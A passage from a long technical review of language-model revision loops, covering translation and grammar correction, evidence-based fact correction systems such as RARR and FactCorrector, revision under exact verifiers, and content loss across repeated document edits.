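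This method doesn't require training the large model, but the small one must be trained on human corrections, and it will learn the correctors' preferences along with their grammar. Park and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-Turbo make the repair, with the doubtful changes marked and a warning against over-correction. Recall rose and precision fell, so those models added changes when asked to remove them. Both models are old, and a current one might do better.

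### The WMT25 correction task

In all of these grammar experiments, the model has to find the errors itself. WMT's 2025 correction task is closer to a revision loop, because the organisers supplied a quality score for each draft translation and marks on the words that seemed wrong, graded by severity. The task covered 6,000 passages translated from English, 1,000 each into Czech, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Three teams entered six systems, and the organisers added two baselines.

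Padmanabhan submitted both the winning system and the one that came last. The winner, the retranslation system described earlier, used up to six small open models and ignored which words were marked. It kept whichever version, new or original, a COMET model rated highest without a human reference. The last-place system replaced the marked words with blanks and used one of the same models to fill them in.

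The organisers reported each entry's change in COMET score and its gain-to-edit ratio. Dividing the change by the ratio gives the implied edit rate. For PACIFICO, for example, the Icelandic score rose by 0.019 with a ratio of 0.054, so the edit rate was 0.35, or about 35 edits per hundred words. The table averages these rates over the languages. Dividing the overall averages instead would give PACIFICO only 18%, because its gain in Icelandic cancels part of its losses elsewhere. The last column gives the change in BLEURT, a different automatic score that compares a translation with the human reference.

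| Entry | Method | COMET change | Implied edit rate | BLEURT change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrey 1 | Retranslate, keep the highest-scoring version | +0.020 | 128% | +0.010 |
| Phrase 1 | Improve fluency, with reasoning steps | +0.003 | 50% | −0.011 |
| Baseline 2 | Edit the draft using detected errors | 0.000 | 23% | −0.004 |
| Baseline 1 | Retranslate, ignoring the draft | 0.000 | over 100% | +0.003 |
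| PACIFICO | Explain the marked errors, then correct | −0.006 | 25% | −0.024 |
| Phrase 3 | Correct errors only | −0.006 | 32% | −0.118 |
| Phrase 2 | Improve fluency | −0.010 | 43% | −0.116 |
| Surrey 2 | Blank out marked words and refill | −0.011 | 152% | −0.011 |

*Leveraging QE-based Explanations for Quality-Informed Corrections* (Sharma, 2025) reports edit rates for the PACIFICO system of 25.1% for Czech, 34.6% for Icelandic, 26.5% for Russian and 22.8% for Ukrainian. The organisers' figures imply similar rates of 25%, 35%, 26% and 24%. This close match suggests that Sharma's rates measure how much the system changed the draft, although the paper presents them as a sign that the system left fewer errors to fix.

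The rates for the two Surrey entries are much harder to accept. Padmanabhan's own ratios imply that the winner edited between 23% and 29% of the text in Czech, Icelandic, Russian and Ukrainian, which fits with it leaving 2,829 of the original drafts (47%) unchanged. For the overall rate to reach 128%, the remaining passages would have needed more than two edits per word. The blank-and-refill entry has BLEU scores above 91 in Czech, Russian and Ukrainian, which is plausible only if Padmanabhan compared its output with the draft. Output that similar to the draft can't have an edit rate of 150%.

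The organisers' additional results don't settle the matter, because they report only changes in similarity to the human references, not edit rates. At least some of the character-overlap scores are also probably wrong. PACIFICO edited only about a quarter of the text, yet its score in Russian fell by 42.9 points out of 100. The winner's score didn't change in five of the six languages, although it had replaced about half of the drafts.

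None of these entries can therefore be called a minimal editor. Baseline 2 and PACIFICO changed much less than a full retranslation would, but they still made one edit for every four words, which is a lot for drafts that had mostly scored well. Phrase's system changed about a third of the text, although it was instructed to correct only errors. Nobody measured how many of those changes were needed to fix errors.

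### How far the result favours rewriting

The task's winning system discarded the draft and retranslated the text from scratch, and it beat every system that tried to repair the draft. Retranslation alone doesn't explain the win, because Baseline 1 also retranslated everything, with a larger model than any of the winner's, and gained nothing. Unlike Baseline 1, the winner could choose among several versions, including the draft, and it chose with the same COMET model that the organisers used for scoring.

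Choosing this way raises the score even if the translations are no better. Suppose there are two equally good translations of every passage, and the COMET score of each contains a random error with a standard deviation $\sigma$. Always keeping the higher score raises the average by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

An error of 0.035 on COMET's 0-to-1 scale would be enough to produce the whole gain of 0.020. The winner's final output came almost equally from the original drafts (2,829) and from one of the new models (2,836). That split would be expected if the two were about equally good, but also if each were really better on half of the passages, so it doesn't prove that the gain is only scoring error.

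Other evidence suggests that the real gain was small. Lavie and colleagues compared translation systems with human ratings and estimate that two systems should differ by 0.048 on this COMET model before one can be 80% confident that people would see a significant difference. The winner's average gain is less than half of that. BLEURT, which was not used in the selection, rose by 0.053 in Icelandic but by only 0.002 on average in the other five languages. The Icelandic improvement is more believable than the rest because the judges there placed the human reference above all the machine translations, and because the drafts were weak. As in the two-state model, a reviser working on a better draft has fewer errors to fix and more correct text it could damage. Padmanabhan acknowledges that human evaluation is needed to tell whether the translations improved.

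The failure of blank-and-refill is also weak evidence against targeted correction, because the system was probably blanking the wrong words. The organisers say the supplied error marks came from automatic quality estimation. In a separate part of the campaign, they tested how well programs could mark errors, using one human annotator's marks as the standard. Averaged over all languages, the best system scored 13.5 out of 100 and a second human annotator scored 47.5.

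Languages such as Maasai and Egyptian Arabic inflate that human average because annotators often marked whole passages in them as wrong. In the six languages of the correction task, the second annotator averaged only 24 and the best program about 11.5. In Japanese and Chinese, the second annotator scored about 12. People evidently agree much less about which exact words are wrong than about whether a translation is good, so even the errors a human verifier marked for a reviser would be uncertain.

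XCOMET-XL, the program behind Baseline 2, had a precision of 14% to 23% in these languages. If the supplied marks were of similar quality, most of the blanks replaced words the human annotator had no objection to. Padmanabhan's prompt also forbade the model to put the removed words back, so every wrongly marked word led to a false correction. The model sometimes made cruder errors too, such as leaving the token "\_\_HEARTBREAK\_\_" in the middle of a Japanese sentence.

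Targeted correction works better when the diagnosis is better. In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 list the location, severity and a suggested fix for each error in translations of e-commerce text. A second model then corrected only the listed errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor, this raised the German score on a reference-based COMET model from 86.4 to 89.9 out of 100. When Opus diagnosed and rewrote the text in a single step, the score was 89.4. The gap was wider for Chinese, at 90.8 against 88.7.

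Most of that gain depended on showing the diagnosing model similar passages from the company's earlier translations. Without them, the two-step method improved the German score by only 0.2 points and the Chinese score by 1.1. Only four of the seven editors that Wang and Wu tried beat the single-step method in German, although six did in Chinese. These are automatic scores, and they don't measure how much of each draft the editors left alone. But the same COMET model that ranked retranslation highest at WMT scored these targeted repairs above the single-step rewrite in both languages, so a general bias toward rewritten text can't explain its WMT result.

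## Correcting factual claims against retrieved evidence

A grammar corrector can find most errors from the sentence alone, but a system that corrects facts needs evidence from outside the text. It starts with a draft, usually written by a language model, that may contain false or invented claims. It searches the web or a set of documents, compares the results with the draft, and edits the draft to agree with them while leaving the rest unchanged.

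The share of the final text that the evidence supports is a bad target on its own, because an editor can raise it without correcting any errors. The editor could paste in a retrieved document or, since the score is a fraction, just delete or add claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and the evidence supports seven. Correcting the other three raises the score from 70% to 100%, but so does deleting them. Adding ten supported claims that nobody asked for raises it to 85% and leaves all three errors in place.

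### RARR

Gao and colleagues designed RARR in 2022 to correct any language model's output without retraining the model. RARR uses PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to write questions, check the draft and edit it, with a few worked examples in the prompt for each step. In one example, the draft says that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes.

1. PaLM writes questions about everything in the draft that might need checking, such as how often the nostrils switch. It does this three times, and RARR pools the questions.
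2. For each question, RARR fetches five pages from Google Search, cuts them into snippets of four sentences and keeps the most relevant snippet.
3. PaLM works out what answer the draft implies and what answer the snippet implies, then decides whether they agree. If they do, RARR leaves the draft alone and moves on to the next snippet. Here the snippet gives about two hours, so they disagree.
4. PaLM names the words that need to change and then writes out the whole draft again with the correction. RARR discards the result if the edit distance is above 50 characters or half the length of the text.

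Gao and colleagues added the size limit because the editor occasionally rewrote a draft to resemble the snippet. The limit would almost certainly have stopped the full rewrite of the Carrow paragraph, but not the change from "hated" to "loved".

The agreement check in the third step also prevents unnecessary edits. When Gao and colleagues removed it, so that every snippet triggered an edit, character-level preservation fell by 6.5 to 8.2 points. An automatic measure of how well the evidence supported the text fell on two of the three test sets and rose slightly on the third. Without the check, the editor changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water" in a draft about how the crown-of-thorns starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef, although the snippet only described ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general.

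Human judges then scored RARR and two older editors, EFEC and LaMDA, on three sets of 150 drafts. EFEC is a small model trained to correct single claims against Wikipedia. LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, has its own procedure for revising a reply after a search. The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of support and preservation. The last column gives the score each editor would have earned by returning the draft unchanged, calculated from the support before editing.

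| Drafts and editor | Sentences supported | Intent fully preserved | Combined score | Score for no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers: EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% | 17.1 | 52.3 |
| Factual answers: LaMDA | 18.3% → 30.4% | 26.0% | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| Factual answers: RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| Reasoning: EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% | 7.1 | 39.4 |
| Reasoning: LaMDA | 15.8% → 27.0% | 40.0% | 30.0 | 27.3 |
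| Reasoning: RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% | 45.9 | 39.4 |
| Dialogue: EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% | 31.9 | 23.3 |
| Dialogue: LaMDA | 16.0% → 27.1% | 21.3% | 16.6 | 27.6 |
| Dialogue: RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% | 41.5 | 23.3 |

EFEC increased support from the evidence the most on every dataset, often by cutting the draft to one sentence or dropping its later sentences. RARR has the best combined score for support and preservation because it kept the author's intent at least 90% of the time. This is a weak comparison because the older editors weren't designed to preserve the original text. In four of six cases, they scored worse than leaving the draft unedited. RARR scored better than the unedited draft every time, but by only 4.7 points on factual answers.

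RARR changed nearly as much text as full correction seems to require, yet more than half of the sentences still lacked support. When Gao and colleagues corrected 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, they preserved 88% of the text, compared with about 90% for RARR. Gao and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap in support comes from the search, which worked well for named people and events but poorly for general statements.

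### Editors trained on planted errors

RARR needs many calls to a very large model. *PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023) replaced its editor with a small model trained on planted errors. GPT-3.5 summarised web pages into a short, accurate statement and then corrupted it, for example by changing "head coach" to "assistant coach" in a statement about the new head coach of the Detroit Lions. A T5 model learned to restore the accurate version using four snippets, some of them irrelevant. The set of about 6,000 examples cost roughly $250.

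PURR beat RARR in both support and preservation on all three sets. On the factual answers, PURR raised the automatic support score from 44.8 to 59.8 and preserved 91.0% of the text, while RARR reached 53.8 and preserved 89.6%. A better editor can therefore improve both at once. PURR's training probably helped, because most of each target text was identical to the input, so the model had little reason to learn rewriting. However, Chen and colleagues used only automatic scores, so nobody checked whether the small edits kept the intended meaning.

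*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) presents FAVA, an editor that also labels each error by type. A wrong name, date or relation usually needs only a changed phrase. The other four types are sentences that are wrong throughout, invented things, opinions stated as facts, and claims that no evidence confirms or refutes. Mishra and colleagues say an editor should generally remove these, which make up nearly half of the errors that annotators found in answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models.

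FAVA's training data came from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which inserted six types of errors into about 35,000 passages. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters then learned to reproduce each damaged passage with tags around the words to delete and the words to insert, so a reader can see every change. On biographies, FAVA raised the share of supported facts by 3.3 points for text from ChatGPT and by 4.4 and 9.3 points for text from two weaker models. When ChatGPT edited its own biographies, the share fell by 8.1 points. The study didn't measure how much of the original text was preserved, so it's unclear how much of FAVA's gain came from deleting claims.

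Prompted models soon caught up with trained editors. Tan, Huang and Wu (2025, *FRED*) applied FAVA's training method to financial text and also tested editors on FAVA's data. On that data, OpenAI's o3 raised factuality, as scored by GPT-4 Turbo, from 34.4 to 92.6, while their best trained editor reached 85.1. They didn't report preservation either, although they had planted the financial errors themselves and could have compared each correction with the original wording.

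### FactCorrector and VELI5

A more recent system, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues' *FACTCORRECTOR* (2026), gives the reviser much more detailed feedback. A critic splits an answer into atoms, short statements that each make one claim, and retrieves up to three Google results for each atom. A language model labels which results support or contradict which atoms, and a probabilistic model combines these labels into the probability that each atom is true. Every atom starts at 0.5. It counts as true if it ends above 0.5, false if it ends below, and unverified if it stays at exactly 0.5, as it does when no result bears on it.

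The reviser receives the original answer and each false atom, along with all the results connected to that atom, each labeled as supporting or contradicting it. It also receives the unverified atoms, with an instruction to remove any that the evidence can't settle. The system keeps the revision only if the share of supported atoms rises, and it repeats the cycle until that share reaches a threshold or stops improving. The procedure doesn't require a small edit, and the prompt includes an instruction not to copy the original answer.

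The same researchers built VELI5, a benchmark of 17,522 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the answers are the forum's most popular ones, and a Mixtral model, instructed to answer incorrectly, wrote the other half. FactCorrector produced the benchmark's corrections, so a system that matches them agrees with FactCorrector but isn't necessarily accurate. The planted errors are also harder to fix with a small edit than a flipped operator in a working function. One answer says that Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous by using his real name and giving interviews, and correcting that means writing a new answer.

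The table shows the share of supported atoms on 200 VELI5 answers. In the "Rewriting from memory" baseline, the model writes a corrected answer without evidence.

| Model | Before | FactCorrector | Rewriting from memory | Atoms per answer, before → after FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 11 → 19 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 8 → 15 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 8 → 10 |
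| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 8 → 15 |

FactCorrector raised the score by 0.21 on average, but rewriting from memory raised it by 0.17, perhaps because the models had seen similar forum posts in training. The score barely distinguishes a corrected answer from one rewritten from memory. FactCorrector's answers also make more claims than the originals, so some of the gain may come from adding true statements. The critic that guides the revision also computes the final score. The winning entry in the WMT correction task had a similar problem.

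Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured preservation only in two side experiments. In one, they gave FactCorrector 100 true one-sentence claims, each with one supporting and one contradicting source. A separate model judged that FactCorrector kept the meaning in 87% of cases with Mixtral, 78% with Granite 4.0 Small, 66% with gpt-oss and 60% with Llama. A single false source can therefore lead to a false correction even when the system also has correct evidence.

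In the other experiment, people examined corrections of 30 VELI5 answers, which had on average 2.3 false atoms and 4.4 true ones. FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the false atoms, but it fully preserved only 60.9% of the true ones and lost 27.7%. Per answer, it fixed roughly 1.6 errors and lost 1.2 true claims. This is far from a minimal edit, although a lost claim isn't a new error and some of these claims may not have been worth keeping.

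### Measuring support and preservation together

Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews this literature and recommends reporting how many claims gained support alongside how much of the original's supported content survived. Few studies do so. Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-to-Correct+*, at least put both goals into the system itself. Their method hides the phrases in a claim that are most likely to need revision, has a language model fill the gaps from retrieved evidence, and scores each candidate $x'$ against the evidence $\mathcal{E}$ and the original claim $x$:

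$$\mathcal{F}(x')=\lambda\cdot\mathrm{support}(x',\mathcal{E})+(1-\lambda)\cdot\mathrm{overlap}(x,x')$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The original claim is also a candidate and has perfect overlap, so the method selects a correction only if its gain in support outweighs its loss of overlap. The method scored up to 14% higher on SARI than the alternatives. But SARI combines everything it measures into one number, and the test claims were single sentences, which contain little other text for an editor to damage.

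*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the trade-off. The study used answers that language models had written from supplied documents. Annotators had marked the unsupported passages in these answers. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, and a program split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims. Qwen2.5-32B then estimated the probability that the document supported each claim.

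Claims that scored below 0.5 received one of three treatments: deletion, replacement with the most similar fragment of the document, or rewriting by a smaller Qwen model. Rewrites went through a second check, which included a search for names and numbers absent from the document. If a rewrite failed, the system tried a source fragment instead, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim. One claim read "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the document didn't give the date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

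Three models judged whether each answer still contained unsupported content.

| | Untouched | Delete | Use source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Judged unsupported by Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged unsupported by Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged unsupported by Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the treatments in the same order, and treatments that kept more of the original answer left more unsupported content behind. The rates the judges reported are unreliable because every judge was too strict. Annotators found unsupported content in 80.8% of the untouched answers, but all three judges flagged a higher share, and Gemma flagged nearly everything.

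Much of the harm from deletion comes from the verifier's errors. Among the claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the annotations, people had marked 17% as unsupported, but the verifier flagged 37%. It caught most of the real problems, but six in ten of its flags were wrong, so deletion removed more than twice as many claims as necessary. The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 sound answers that the detector had flagged by mistake. The detector had correctly passed another 1,581 sound answers, so the system needlessly edited about 8% of all sound answers. With a more precise verifier, every treatment would keep more of the text.

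The retention figures, like the judges, should be treated with caution. In one restaurant summary, the system replaced a claim about the "classy and casual" ambiance with a source sentence about the overwhelming menu. The measure counts this as retained content, although none of the original claim remains.

### Errors that these scores miss

A bad source can lead to an edit that is small, well supported and wrong. RARR edited a draft that correctly said the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. The search had found a page promoting the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, so RARR changed "NBC" to "MeTV". The edit preserves almost all of the draft, and a judge who sees only the retrieved snippet might accept it.

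Gao and colleagues also describe a draft containing the claim that California produces the most peaches. A search using that sentence found a page supporting it. A search using the neutral question of which state produces the most found a newer article with South Carolina as the answer. They present this as a case where a question avoids confirmation bias. But California has long grown several times as many peaches as South Carolina, so the neutral search led to a false correction.

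Using more sources helps only if they are independent. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) criticises correction systems that rely on a single retrieval channel, because they inherit its biases and gaps. Santra and colleagues address this by running five search methods and taking a majority vote on the corrections. The vote protects against a poor search method, but for their general-knowledge claims all five methods search the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so they can all find the same outdated page.

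An error that the verifier never examines stays in the text unchanged. In a check of 40 drafts, RARR's questions fully covered a little over 80%, so some drafts contained claims that it never looked up. RARR also tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence for or against it, so invented claims can remain.

Deleting such claims can also remove true statements, since many are hard to confirm. Gao and colleagues give the example "Video games require electricity", which is so obvious that web pages tend not to state it. A system that removes unverified claims would probably cut it. If a search on the Carrow paragraph found nothing about the ferry, such a system would get a higher factuality score for deleting a true sentence.

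## Experiments on repeated revision

A revision loop can fail because the verifier misleads the model or because the model can't act on a correct report. In fact correction, both causes can be present, since a search may find the wrong page and the editor may misuse the page it gets. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ruled out a misleading verifier in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by setting only requirements that a program can check exactly, so any failures had to come from the model.

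### Revision with a perfect verifier

In exact-length tasks, the text had to have a precise number of words and keep a few required words or phrases. In lexical tasks, it had to include given words, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a sentence. Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence. There were 480 cases of each type.

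A model wrote a first draft, and a program reported every violation, for example that the draft had 120 words and the model should remove 20 to reach the target of 100. The model then revised the draft, with a new report each time, until it met all the requirements or had made eight revisions. The table shows how often some of the 19 models met all the requirements on the first draft and within eight revisions.

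| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean after eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% → 43.0% | 47.3% → 65.4% | 91.9% → 98.5% | 69.0% |
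| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% → 30.0% | 24.6% → 40.2% | 75.0% → 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 nearly always succeeded, so the revision loop does not inevitably fail. In the exact-length results, revision accounted for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's success. The model met the requirements in 5.2% of cases on the first draft, 63.0% after two revisions and 99.6% after eight.

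Skill at revising doesn't follow model size. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had a higher average than four of the seven larger systems that Jiang and colleagues accessed through commercial interfaces. To check whether Llama had just started from better drafts, they had it and three other small models revise the same drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. Starting from GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM 8.3%. Llama led by at least 42.5 percentage points in all six such comparisons.

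Under the stopping rule, the model never revises a draft that has passed, so the EIR is zero and the loop is about the most favourable possible. But the ECR fell in later revisions. Qwen3.7 Plus fixed 17% of its failing lexical drafts in the first revision. At that rate, its pass rate would have reached about 89% after eight revisions, but it reached only 65.4%, with a gain of 0.6 points over the last four.

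The tests barely measure preservation. A model could pass by discarding its draft and writing a new text of exactly 100 words that includes the required phrases. Jiang and colleagues did check two models' exact-length results for lost names and other entities. Their figures imply that about 97% of Llama 3.1 70B's successful texts kept all of them, compared with about 73% of Qwen3.7 Plus's. But a text that kept all its entities may still have changed the claims about them.

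### Requested and actual changes

Word counts make it easy to compare the size of an edit with the size of the request. Let $d_t$ be the number of words by which draft $t$ exceeds its target, $c_t$ the change the verifier requests, and $a_t$ the change the model makes. Then

$$c_t=-d_t \qquad\qquad d_{t+1}=d_t+a_t$$

If a draft has 120 words and the target is 100, the verifier requests a change of −20 words. A model undershoots if it removes only 10 words, which leaves 110. If it removes 50, it overshoots and leaves 70, which is further from the target than the original 120, and the verifier then requests a change of +30.

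Suppose a model always makes the same share $g$ of the requested change, so that $a_t=g\,c_t$. The error then follows a simple rule:

$$d_{t+1}=(1-g)\,d_t$$

Ignoring the fact that words come in whole numbers, a draft that starts 20 words too long develops like this:

| Share of the request carried out | Start | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 3 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
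| 0.5 (undershoot) | +20 | +10 | +5 | +2.5 |
| 1 (exact) | +20 | 0 | – | – |
| 1.5 (overshoot) | +20 | −10 | +5 | −2.5 |
| 2.5 (large overshoot) | +20 | −30 | +45 | −67.5 |

A loop can therefore correct moderate undershoot or overshoot if it has enough rounds, but not if the model doesn't respond or makes every change at least twice as large as requested.

The share isn't constant in real models, so Jiang and colleagues measured a *response curve* for each of ten models. They gave every model the same drafts with requests to add or remove 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words, and recorded the median change for each request. Curves from 24 texts correlated strongly with curves from 48 different texts, so the curves describe stable tendencies of the models.

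On those 48 texts, Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, although 21% of its edits left the draft further from the target. Qwen3 8B moved in the right direction only 47% of the time and left the word count unchanged in half of its revisions. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request between removing 10 words and adding 20, so this model tends to leave the length unchanged when a draft is already close to the target. The larger Qwen3 32B could delete too many words when asked to shorten a draft and add too few when asked to lengthen one.

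Training can make a model more cautious without making it more accurate. Before instruction training, 47% of Qwen3 8B's edits increased the error. Afterwards 14% did, but the share of revisions that left the length unchanged rose from 36% to 50%. The training therefore reduced harmful edits partly by making the model under-correct more often.

A good response curve doesn't guarantee exact lengths. Gemma 2 9B's median changes stay fairly close to the requests in both directions, yet it completed only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, probably because its individual changes scatter around the median. A model that always missed by three words, as often above as below, could have a perfect curve without ever hitting the target.

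The curves also predict ordinary runs poorly. Across nine models, a model's own curve predicted its edits with an average error of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for a single curve shared by all nine. For six of the models, predicting no change in length was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

### Repeated drafts and earlier dialogue

In most failed runs, the model reproduced one of its earlier drafts exactly. This happened in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs. Depending on the task, between 49% and 71% of failed runs ended with the same draft three times in a row, even though the model had received a complete and correct list of faults.

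When a model repeats its drafts, later revisions are less likely to succeed. Jiang and colleagues studied exact-length runs that were still unsolved after four revisions, adjusting for the size of the remaining error, the missing phrases and the earlier edits. They estimated that the odds of success in the next four rounds were about 95% lower at the highest level of repetition than with none. An unusually hard task could lead to both repetition and failure, so this result doesn't show that repetition causes failure.

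More rounds of revision rarely fixed a failed run. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs from six small models up to the 32nd revision. Twelve succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 stopped because the dialogue had become longer than the model could read.

A growing dialogue might cause the repetition, since the model can copy any earlier draft in the prompt. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took 203 exact-length runs at a point where a draft had just repeated and continued each one twice, once with the whole dialogue and once with only the task, the current draft and the verifier's latest report.

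Removing the dialogue raised the share of runs in which the next draft was new by 42.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2 points for GLM-4 9B. More edits also went in the right direction. But the final success rate rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM, and the study's two statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether Llama's gain could be due to chance.

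On other tasks, removing the dialogue sometimes made repetition worse. For Gemma, Qwen and Falcon models on lexical and compositional tasks, removing it changed the share of next drafts that were new by between −60.6 and +36.0 points. Final success changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points in eight of the nine comparisons, and the ninth had only 11 cases.

Some of the harm from removing the history comes from repeating a prompt. These models always chose the most probable next word, so the same prompt should give the same text. If a model returned its draft unchanged at the first revision, removing the history gives it that prompt again, and it should return the same draft. Some of the effects reversed when Jiang and colleagues left out such cases. Removing the history may be worth trying when a revision loop is stuck, but it doesn't give a model the ability to make the requested change accurately.

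### Long chains of edits

Nobody has a complete list of what a revision of an ordinary document should preserve. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided the need for one by using edits that a second instruction undoes. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each expense category, then has to merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would recover the original accounts, so any real difference is damage.

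Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of documents and editing tasks from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each of 19 models made ten round trips, or 20 edits, on documents of a few thousand tokens. Every edit took place in a new session, where the model saw the current files and some irrelevant ones but not the original or the earlier instructions. The score after $k$ edits compares the original document $s$ with the version $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ recovered after $k/2$ round trips:

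$$\mathrm{RS@}k=\mathrm{sim}(s,\hat{s}_{k/2})$$

Each domain has its own similarity function. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, compares each part with the original, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. Edit distance would score these two changes similarly. GPT-5.4, used as a general-purpose judge, was also a poor substitute. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the domain scores on the harder cases, where the two documents had similar lengths.

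The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the models. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
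| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The first three, the frontier models of the time, lost an average of 25% of the content, as measured by these scores. One wrong quantity can lower a recipe's score by several points, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Short tests also poorly predicted the results of long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

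The average scores fall more slowly than the first round trip would suggest. If GPT-5.4 had lost 5.7% of what remained in every round trip, its score after ten would have been about 56, not 71.5. The average covers both easy and hard documents, and its decline slows because the easy ones keep their high scores. Each session started afresh, so the slower decline doesn't mean that the model became more careful. GPT-5.4's score continued to fall, reaching 58.7 when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits.

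Most round trips did little harm, which the averages don't show. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss. Stronger models had these large drops later and in fewer rounds. A user who finds no damage in the first few edits may therefore have learned little about the next ten.

Weaker models lost content mainly by deleting it, while frontier models lost it mostly by altering it. Laban and colleagues distinguished deletion from alteration by counting elements, such as ingredients, before and after each round trip. They treated a drop in the count as deletion and attributed the rest of the loss to alteration. Altered content is probably harder for a reader to notice, because a recipe with too much butter still looks complete.

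Results varied widely between domains. Of the 19 models, 17 could edit Python code with practically no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 domains. Scores also fell more on longer documents. After two edits, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on documents of 10,000. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 and 59.9. Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8.

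Giving the models tools for reading files, writing files and running code made the results worse. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and four GPT models lost about 6 points on average. Tools can let a model change one line without copying the rest, but the models still wrote out files themselves more often than they edited them with code. They also read two to five times as much input when using the tools. The tools were also basic, so the result is weak evidence about patch formats, in which a model outputs only its changes.

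### What a round trip can confuse

A round-trip score measures the combined result of two edits. If a model converts the amounts in a ledger to euros and back, and one amount comes back wrong, we can't tell from the score which conversion failed. A high score also doesn't show that the first edit was any good, since a model that returned the file unchanged both times would score 100.

Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify about 12,400 edits to check whether the tested models had attempted them. In 93.8% of the edits, the tested model had at least partly attempted the task, and the low scores came mainly from failed attempts. But the models only partly carried out 16.7% of the edits. A half-finished edit is usually easier to undo, so the scores may overstate how well the models preserve content when they follow the instructions fully. A weakness in the comparison program can also bias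 a score, because nobody can anticipate every way of writing the same information.

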